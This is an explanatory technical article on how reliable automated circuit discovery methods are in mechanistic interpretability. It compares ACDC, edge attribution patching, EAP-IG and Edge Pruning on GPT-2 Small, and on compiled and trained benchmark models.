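# How trustworthy are automated circuit discovery pipelines?

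## What do automated circuit discovery pipelines do, and how can they be wrong?

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network learns in training. Researchers first did this work by hand, one behaviour at a time. Since about 2023 they have automated more and more of it, including by using language models to describe what the software finds. Some people hope to use the resulting claims about how a model works to check whether it is safe, so it matters how often those claims are false.

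### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output back into it. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head can carry a name from the beginning of a sentence to the end. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately.

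GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. It is tiny compared with current models, but it remains a standard test bed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) both use it.

All outputs add up in the residual stream, so a component can read the output of any earlier component, not just those in the layer directly below. Each of these connections is an edge. A head has three separate inputs. The query and key together determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Counting these inputs separately gives 32,491 edges for 156 components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count 32,923 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic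 Interpretability*, which is exactly three more per head, presumably because they also count the links from the three inputs to the head itself.

A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that is hypothesised to carry out one behaviour. The basic experiment for finding one is activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes it as three runs of the model: the first on the original prompt, the second on a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information, and the third a repeat of either run with a single internal value swapped in from the other. If the swap changes the answer, that value mattered.

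Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Zero is the crudest choice, since later components may depend on receiving the usual average. An average over sentences with random names removes the information about which name a head passes on but keeps the fact that it passes on a name. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's output, which is called faithfulness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published analyses and found that no two had used the same procedure.

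Heads and MLPs are large units, and the neurons inside an MLP are not much easier to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many pipelines therefore work with features, which are directions in the model's activations that are each meant to represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder learns features by reconstructing the activations from only a few active features at a time. A transcoder also uses a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict a whole MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

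### Two circuits found by hand

Most tests of automated methods lean on a few circuits that people worked out themselves, and two of these come up throughout the literature.

The first is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". It scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this behavior with 26 attention heads in seven classes. The core of the explanation is an algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated "John". S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name mover heads, whose attention then shifts away from "John". The name mover heads copy the name they still attend to, which raises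 the score of "Mary".

They found the heads by working backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a component's effect along one chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. They first looked for heads that directly change the gap between the two names' logits, then for heads that feed into those heads, and so on. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of the gap remained.

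They also nearly missed some backup heads. As a check, they knocked out all the name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the gap shrank by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Even then, a more aggressive search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is still incomplete. It also covers only attention heads, with the MLPs left running as normal.

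The second task is greater-than. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the total probability of valid two-digit endings (those above 32) minus that of invalid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the start year to end in "01", which makes nearly every ending valid and so removes the information the model needs.

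Path patching back from the output first identified MLPs 8 to 11, and then a handful of attention heads in layers 5 to 9. The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs (most clearly 9 and 10) raise the scores of later years. When only the circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received "01", the score was still 72.7%. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6%. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later used a different method and also identified MLP 10 and head 1 in layer 9, which is some reassurance that the main parts are right.

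These analyses are careful, but neither came with a tested list of edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to write the lists to use as an answer key. They largely connected every member of one group to every member of the next, which gave 1,041 edges for IOI and 262 for greater-than. For greater-than, they also left out many connections into the middle-layer heads, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit, and called this a compromise. They warn that the lists are "not 100% reliable". In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) later found that about half of the greater-than edges could be removed without any loss of faithfulness, and about 20% of the IOI edges with little loss. An algorithm scored against these lists is penalized for correctly leaving out any of those edges.

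### From a model to an audit

A full pipeline starts with a person choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a metric to measure it. The remaining steps are roughly as follows.

1. Learn features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Pipelines that look for circuits of whole heads and MLPs skip this step.
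2. Score the connections, by patching them one at a time or by estimating the effect of patching from gradients.
3. Prune away whatever scores low. What remains is either a circuit for a task or an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.
4. Label the parts. A language model typically receives passages of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description.
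5. Store the results where others can search them. On Neuronpedia, a public site for this purpose, users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and co-authors from five organisations.
6. Use the results in an audit, where investigators try to establish whether a model has, say, a hidden goal or some knowledge that it does not reveal.

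Few projects run all six steps as one program. More often, one group trains the features, another writes the labels in the catalogue, and an auditor later looks them up without having seen how the features or labels were made.

Researchers automate circuit discovery mostly to save labour, because 30 million features are too many to read through. The IOI analysis took a team of researchers and covered one type of sentence in one small model. ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, produced an IOI circuit in 8 minutes on a single GPU, although that run used a coarse version of the graph and some larger runs took several hours. Even with automation, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues still grouped related features by hand, and they estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The joint review lists automating the whole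 process, from hypothesis to validation, as an open question.

### How the output goes wrong

The simplest error is a false positive, a part that the pipeline reports although the model does not use it as described. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with a permissive threshold, it returned many heads that the hand analysis does not mention, and they counted these as extraneous. Most of them probably are, but the hand analysis is known to be incomplete, so some could be real parts of the circuit that people overlooked.

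Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the output points to them. For example, the IOI circuit contains heads that push against the correct name, but ACDC did not find them at any threshold when it was set to maximise the gap between the two names. With that objective, removing a component that lowers the score counts as an improvement, so the algorithm removes it.

A pipeline can also find the right part of a model but describe it wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an explanation of the IOI circuit by the language model GPT-5, in which the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit. In the hand analysis, these heads redirect the attention of the name movers, which then change the logits. GPT-5's explanation sounds plausible but would mislead someone who wanted to intervene on the S-inhibition heads.

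Results can also change when someone reruns the pipeline. Makou and colleagues repeated the same search on fresh samples of the same kind of input and got different sets of edges, which nevertheless seemed to carry out the same computation. An unstable result can therefore still be useful, but it is wrong to claim that its particular edges, and no others, are the mechanism.

Finally, readers can generalize a true finding too far. Wang and colleagues built their IOI sentences from 15 templates. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" is added in the middle, so that both names occur twice, GPT-2 Small prefers the wrong name 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. Attribution graphs are even narrower, because each describes a single prompt. According to the joint review, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and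 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

Only false positives and omissions have standard measures, and these require a reference circuit. Precision is the share of reported items that are in the true circuit. Recall is the share of items in the true circuit that the method reports. The false-positive rate is the share of items *outside* the true circuit that the method reports. It is easy to confuse with the share of reported items that are wrong, but the two can differ greatly.

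The greater-than task has 262 true edges among 32,923. If a method finds all 262 and wrongly accepts just 1% of the rest, it has perfect recall and a low false-positive rate. But 1% of the remaining 32,661 edges is about 327, so only 262 of the 589 edges it reports are correct, a precision of about 45%. A positive result on a good medical test is unreliable for the same reason when the disease is rare.

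A pipeline can also have high precision but low recall. In one greater-than run, ACDC returned 68 edges, all of them in the reference circuit, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 26%. Those edges still included all five types of component in the circuit. The result is a decent sketch of the mechanism but a poor basis for saying that nothing else is involved, so whether it counts as a success depends on how it is used.

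Precision also depends on the size of the reference circuit and on whether edges or heads are counted. For IOI, whose reference circuit has 1,041 edges, the same 1% false-positive rate would give a precision of about 77%. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores greater-than by attention heads instead of edges, against a reference of eight heads out of 144. A 1% rate then means one or two false heads and a precision of about 85%, although the behaviour and the model are the same.

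## How do the search algorithms decide what belongs to a circuit?

Any subset of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges could be the circuit for a task. Nobody can test that many subsets, so every search algorithm takes a shortcut. ACDC tests edges one at a time and discards those that don't seem to matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, while Edge Pruning trains a switch for each edge. These shortcuts fail in different ways, some of which can be predicted by hand.

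### The effect of a single edge

Most of the methods build on activation patching, applied to a single edge. The model runs on the original or "clean" prompt, except that one edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The causal effect of the edge is the resulting change in some metric M, such as the gap between the two names' logits in IOI:

effect(e) = M(clean prompt, with edge e set to its corrupted value) − M(clean prompt)

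Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every edge. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that this took too much compute even for GPT-2 Small, so they did it only for a smaller model.

The effect of a single edge can also be misleading. Suppose a component has two inputs, a and b, and outputs min(1, a + b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is an OR gate, because either input is enough to make the output 1. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the output falls from 1 to 0. But setting only a to 0 gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and setting only b to 0 gives the same result. Each edge has a causal effect of zero on its own, although together they cause the entire fall.

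### ACDC

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time.

1. Replace the edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
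3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

ACDC keeps removed edges at their corrupted values during all later tests, so it measures what an edge contributes given the edges it has already removed. In the toy example, where the output is a OR b, ACDC tests a first, finds no change in the output and removes it. When it then tests b, a is already 0, so the output drops to 0 and b stays. If it had started with b, it would have kept a instead. When Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate into a one-layer transformer, ACDC reported only one of the two inputs.

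Someone has to choose the order of removal. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. The numbering of heads has no meaning, but Conmy and colleagues got better results on one task by reversing the order of heads.

Researchers also choose the threshold τ, which has a large effect on the result. One ACDC test case was a small model with 1,377 edges that completes the documentation of a Python function. ACDC returned 258 edges with τ = 0.005 and 34 with τ = 0.095, and neither threshold is obviously correct. The smaller circuit closely resembles the one found by hand, but when run alone, both circuits give the right answer a lower logit than the wrong ones on average.

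The threshold τ applies to each edge removal separately, so it does not limit the total divergence. The run with τ = 0.095 removed more than 1,300 edges and ended with a divergence of 1.2, over twelve times the threshold.

### Edge attribution patching

EAP avoids the one-by-one tests by using calculus. If the metric changes smoothly as an edge's value changes, its slope at the clean value gives an estimate of what a larger change would do. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

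score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. This is the first-order Taylor approximation of the causal effect. One run on each prompt supplies all the outputs, and one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, supplies all the gradients. The cost is therefore two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. EAP then averages the absolute scores over many pairs and keeps the k highest-scoring edges, with k again chosen by hand. Because it ignores the sign, it can keep components that push against the right answer, which ACDC tends to lose when it maximises the logit gap.

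In the toy example, EAP scores both edges at zero and drops both inputs, which is worse than ACDC's result. On the clean prompt, a + b is 2, well above the ceiling, so a slight change in either input leaves the output at 1 and the gradient is zero. An older gradient-based method that Conmy and colleagues tried on their version of the gate also missed both inputs.

EAP's estimate is correct here, since each edge by itself has zero causal effect. But in other cases, flat gradients make the estimate wrong. If the output were min(1, 2a), with a as the only input, patching a from 1 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The slope at a = 1 is still zero, so EAP would miss the edge that determines the output. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives this problem, known as saturation, as the main reason EAP underestimates important edges.

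EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. On the clean prompt, the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead.

EAP can also overstate effects. When Syed and colleagues compared its scores with exact patching on the Python task, they found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), and EAP appeared to overstate effects about twofold, based on the fitted line. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so estimates based on the initial slope were too high. Even so, EAP did better than ACDC overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues suggested pruning with EAP first and then running ACDC on what remains, which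 worked better than EAP alone on the Python task.

### EAP-IG

EAP-IG deals with saturation by measuring the slope at several points. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted it from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which parts of an input matter to a network. They blend the two prompts in m steps, from almost fully corrupted to fully clean, and average the gradient over the blends:

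score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words when they enter the model) of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps, found little improvement beyond 3 and settled on 5, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

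In the toy example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. The slope is 1 in the first half, while their sum is below the ceiling, and 0 in the second. Each input's score is the average, 0.5 (ignoring the sign), so EAP-IG keeps both. With five steps, two points fall where the slope is 1 and the scores are 0.4, which makes no practical difference.

The exact effect of each edge here is 0, so EAP-IG's estimate is wrong, but it still finds the right circuit. Hanna and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's estimation errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. But it agreed better on the few dozen most important edges, and its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better on four of six tasks.

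A few high-scoring edges can matter this much because a circuit has to be connected. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, so many of the heads it selected had nothing feeding into them. A clean-up step removes such heads, and in circuits meant to have 100 or 200 edges, it removed every edge. Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem by growing the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. This prevents dead ends on the output side but doesn't guarantee a path from the input.

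EAP-IG computes some of its gradients on blends of two prompts. These blends don't correspond to any text, so the gradients describe the model in a state it never enters in normal use. EAP-IG can also underrate backup components, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference in a component's output between the two prompts. A component that does little on either prompt will score low however good the gradient is. The toy example avoids this problem because both of its inputs are active on the clean prompt, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit do much of their copying only after the name movers are removed.

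### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, do not score edges separately at all. They freeze the model's weights and give every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that works like a dimmer switch. The input to component i becomes

inputᵢ = Σⱼ (mⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) y′ⱼ)

where yⱼ and y′ⱼ are the clean and corrupted outputs of an earlier component j, and mⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge between them. A mask of 1 lets the clean value through and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together, to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.

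Gradient descent requires masks that vary continuously, but each edge must end up either in the circuit or out of it. During training, the method therefore draws the masks from a distribution that puts much of its probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1. After training, it rounds the remaining values to 0 or 1, with a cut-off usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a second mask for each component, which switches off all the component's outgoing edges at once, because they had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone.

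Edge Pruning adjusts the masks together, so it can account for interactions that a ranking ignores. This does not help with the OR gate, because any two masks that add up to 1, including 1 and 0, reproduce the toy output perfectly, and the penalty discourages a larger sum. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Edge Pruning on this gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, it kept one input, and the masks' starting values determined which.

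The methods differ greatly in running time. Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of them on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using one H100 GPU and circuits with about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so extra examples add almost nothing to its running time. It also works on much larger models with enough hardware. For CodeLlama-13B, a coding model with 3.9 million edges, each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs and returned a circuit of 1,000 to 1,500 edges.

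### Why backup parts go missing

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all lose at least one input of an OR gate. EAP loses both because it takes the gradient only at the clean prompt. Averaging the gradient along a path, as EAP-IG does, can recover them. ACDC and Edge Pruning look for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's output. On these prompts, one input of an OR gate reproduces it just as well as two, so dropping the second is correct by that standard, and more computing time would not prevent it.

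Leaving out half of each OR gate is an error if someone claims that the circuit contains every edge the model uses, but the remaining edges can be enough to produce the behaviour. The omission matters most to someone who wants to switch the behaviour off, because the input that the search left out can still produce it alone.

Chen and colleagues recover the missing edges by patching in two directions. The methods above use noising, which starts from a clean run and inserts corrupted values. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores clean values. In the toy example, the corrupted run outputs 0, and restoring either a or b raises the output to 1, so denoising finds both. EAP also works in this direction, because the slope at a = b = 0 is 1.

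Denoising has the opposite weakness. An AND gate such as max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Corrupting either input changes the output to 0, so noising finds both. Restoring only one leaves the output at 0, so denoising finds neither. If a component adds its inputs, both directions find them. Chen and colleagues therefore run each search in both directions and combine the results, which at most doubles the computation. They also classify edges by which direction finds them: edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and the rest belong to what they call ADDER gates. The two circuits must be about the same size, or edges from ADDER gates are misclassified.

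On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the edges in each group behaved roughly as their labels predict. When one of two edges was removed, OR gates kept nearly all of their effect on the output (0.27 out of 0.28, measured as KL divergence), AND gates kept almost none (at most 0.04 out of 0.50), and ADDER gates kept about half. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because the sorting already selects OR edges for having little effect when removed one at a time. The groups also match the hand analysis, which is stronger evidence. The OR gates mostly join heads with the same role, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover, while the AND gates join heads with different roles.

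The most practical test was to remove a circuit from the model and measure how accurately the model still did the task. After Chen and colleagues removed a 100-edge IOI circuit found by standard EAP, accuracy was still 74%. Removing a circuit of the same size found by two-way EAP left it at 51%. The two-way versions of ACDC (73% to 63%) and Edge Pruning (76% to 66%) brought smaller gains, as one would expect if those methods already find one input of each gate. Denoising alone did almost as well on this test, but its circuits reproduced the model's output less well, while the two-way circuits reproduced it about as well as the standard ones.

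Testing both removal and restoration can still miss some kinds of redundancy. Chen and colleagues mention XOR gates, which respond when exactly one input is active. Another example is a component that needs any two of three inputs. Removing one input when all three are present changes nothing, and neither does restoring one when none are present. Testing every combination of edges would settle such cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional edge.

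### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep EAP's basic design but fix specific weaknesses. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over all the words in a prompt. An edge that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another therefore totals zero and is left out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at every word can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word. On IOI, preventing the cancellation changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while switching to a different sample of the data changed about 4%.

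The position-aware version scores each position separately and includes edges that carry information from one position to another. On the greater-than task, its circuits were as faithful as the position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. When prompts differ in length, a person or a language model must first divide them into comparable parts, such as the subject and the start year, which is another possible source of error.

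*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves credit as it passes backwards from layer to layer, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). This should stop credit from vanishing where the gradient is zero, and it needs only one backward pass, while EAP-IG needs several. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which uses curvature as well as slope. Curvature should help where an effect levels off gradually. But min(1, a + b) is completely flat around the clean prompt, so a correction that used only the curvature at that point would still give both inputs a score of zero.

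Users can check a circuit by running several search algorithms and seeing where they agree. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and others partly for this purpose. Agreement is good evidence against errors that only one method makes, such as a bad gradient estimate, but much weaker evidence against errors that the methods share. In their standard forms, ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all patch in the same direction, so they could share any errors that this choice causes.

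Another common safeguard is to rank edges by a score that takes little compute, then confirm the top-ranked ones by direct intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes this as usual practice. The check catches edges that EAP has overrated. But testing one edge at a time would undo EAP-IG's success on the toy example, because patching either a or b alone changes nothing, so a researcher would reject both. To confirm edges that can stand in for each other, the researcher has to patch them together.

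## How well do they recover circuits that are already known?

The most direct way to test a search algorithm is to run it on a model whose circuit is already known and count its mistakes. Few such models exist. Researchers have used real language models whose circuits people worked out by hand, though those circuits may be wrong. They have also compiled programs directly into a transformer's weights, which makes the circuit nearly certain but gives a model unlike any that training produces. Training a small model to contain a chosen circuit is a compromise between the two.

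### Circuits found by hand

The first results with ACDC looked good, including the greater-than run in which all 68 reported edges were in the answer key. Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and plotted ACDC's recall against its false-positive rate, producing a ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ACDC had a higher AUROC than two older pruning methods on both IOI and greater-than. But its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric, and it failed at some settings.

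Like the false-positive rate, AUROC ignores how rare true edges are, so a decent score can come with poor precision. Suppose the scores of true and false edges follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.81. A cut-off that admits 1% of the false edges would then admit only about 14% of the true ones. In the greater-than graph, it would select about 36 true edges and 327 false ones, a precision of 10%.

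The answer key can also be wrong. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the hand-made IOI circuit against GPT-2 Small itself. They replaced each component's output with its value on another prompt and counted how often the model's answer changed. Replacing a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. But some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

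These averages exclude the first MLP. Replacing its output changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but it isn't in the known circuit because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. It may do general processing that every task needs, rather than anything specific to IOI. The model still can't do the task without it, yet reporting it counts against an algorithm as a false positive.

### Programs compiled into weights

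Tracr avoids this uncertainty by building a transformer from a known program. A researcher writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do, and Tracr compiles it into the transformer's weights. According to *Tracr* (2023), one purpose is to create test cases for interpretability tools.

Two compiled programs became standard tests. The first calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x", and the second reverses a list. Bhaskar and colleagues reported in 2024 that Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC also recovered both perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it removed edges by setting their values to zero. It did poorly on both when it used its usual method of replacing those values with ones from corrupted prompts.

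That is probably partly due to the answer key. Miller and colleagues found that in the "x" program, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping in the corrupted value changes nothing, but setting the edge to zero destroys the information and breaks the program. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not when corrupted values are used. A key written for zero ablation wrongly penalises methods that use corrupted values when they leave the edge out. This can happen even in a model compiled from a known program, so it can happen in other models too.

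Perfect recovery of two tiny programs is also weak evidence about trained models. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are exactly zero, so a component outside the circuit often does nothing. Trained networks often use one direction in the activations to represent several concepts, which a Tracr model doesn't have to do. An algorithm can therefore do very well on these models even if it can't separate a small real effect from background noise. *Tracr* lists limited realism among the compiler's limitations and says that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model.

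### Models trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to get a known answer in a more natural model. They start with a program whose parts they know and a new transformer that has more attention heads than the program needs. They assign each part of the program to a head or MLP, then train the transformer on three objectives:

- It must give the same answers as the program.
- If one part of the program takes its value from a different input, and the head or MLP assigned to that part takes its value from the same input, the program and the transformer must still agree.
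- If a spare component takes its value from a different input, the transformer's answer must not change.

They added the third objective. An older version of the training used only the first two, and components outside the intended circuit influenced the output.

The InterpBench collection has 86 of these models. Of these, 85 implement small programs, such as one that labels tokens as rare or common. The other does a simplified version of IOI and has six layers of four heads each. Its circuit is far more cleanly separated from the rest of the model than the one in GPT-2 Small. Replacing a component in the circuit changes the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, while replacing one outside it does so at most 0.1% of the time.

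Gupta and colleagues then compared five search methods on 16 of the program models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, and plain EAP came last. A randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC would be higher than a randomly chosen one from EAP about 91% of the time. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but 16 models may be too few to detect a difference. Gupta and colleagues published no precision or false-positive rate for individual circuits, so their results rank the methods but don't show how many of the reported edges would be wrong.

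Gupta and colleagues' trained models seem to be harder to analyse than compiled ones. On most programs, ACDC's AUROC was at least as high on the compiled (Tracr) version as on the trained version. Their models also seem more like ordinarily trained ones. When they ablated everything ACDC had rejected, at a range of thresholds, accuracy changed much as it did in ordinarily trained models, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation for Tracr models was 0.57.

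But Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients after being trained to pass every swap test. They suspect that the small gradients are why EAP did so badly. If so, EAP's low score is partly a result of how they trained the models.

The known circuits may also omit components that affect the output. For the 16 models in the comparison, training swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. Two such components could therefore learn to act as backups for each other, like the inputs of an OR gate, and swapping either one alone would not reveal this. For later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped about half of the components outside the circuit at once to discourage this.

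Some spare components also matter under a different ablation. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, setting a typical spare component to zero changed the output 75% of the time, but replacing its value with one from another input almost never did. The component presumably supplies a constant that later parts rely on. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on how the circuit is defined, the same problem Miller and colleagues ran into with Tracr.

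### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many search methods but no common way to compare them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed data, a private test set and a public leaderboard. Its circuit track has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

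Nobody has a reliable reference circuit for most of these combinations, so the main scores measure faithfulness. Let m be the gap between the logits of the right answer and of the answer to the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same gap as the full model. To avoid depending on one threshold, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas:

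CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of edges in the circuit Cₖ. CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well a circuit does the task. It can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that push against the right answer. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

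One column of the benchmark does use a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model with the InterpBench method and report each search method's AUROC on it. The table shows this AUROC next to the CMD on IOI for three of the language models.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
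| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |

Mueller and colleagues rank the input version of EAP-IG first overall, based on its CMD and CPR results. On the known circuit, it does slightly worse than plain EAP. The version that blends activations layer by layer does best on that circuit, but its lead may be due to chance. Random scores should get 0.5 on average but got 0.44, so chance can apparently shift the result by several hundredths in a model this small.

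Exact patching has the best CMD in the table for GPT-2 Small, but it scored 0.28 on the known circuit, so it ranked false edges above true ones more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does badly because it is slow, which led them to run it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. Neither reason obviously explains a score well below chance.

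The comparison omits two well-known methods, ACDC and Edge Pruning. It also omits precision and recall, although Mueller and colleagues name these as the measures that can be computed when the circuit is known.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. It is an area measured over the share of edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only about 1% of the score. The reference circuit for greater-than has 0.8% of GPT-2 Small's edges. A method whose circuits didn't work at all up to a size of 2% and worked perfectly from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.035, close to the best scores in the table, even though every circuit of a realistic size was useless.

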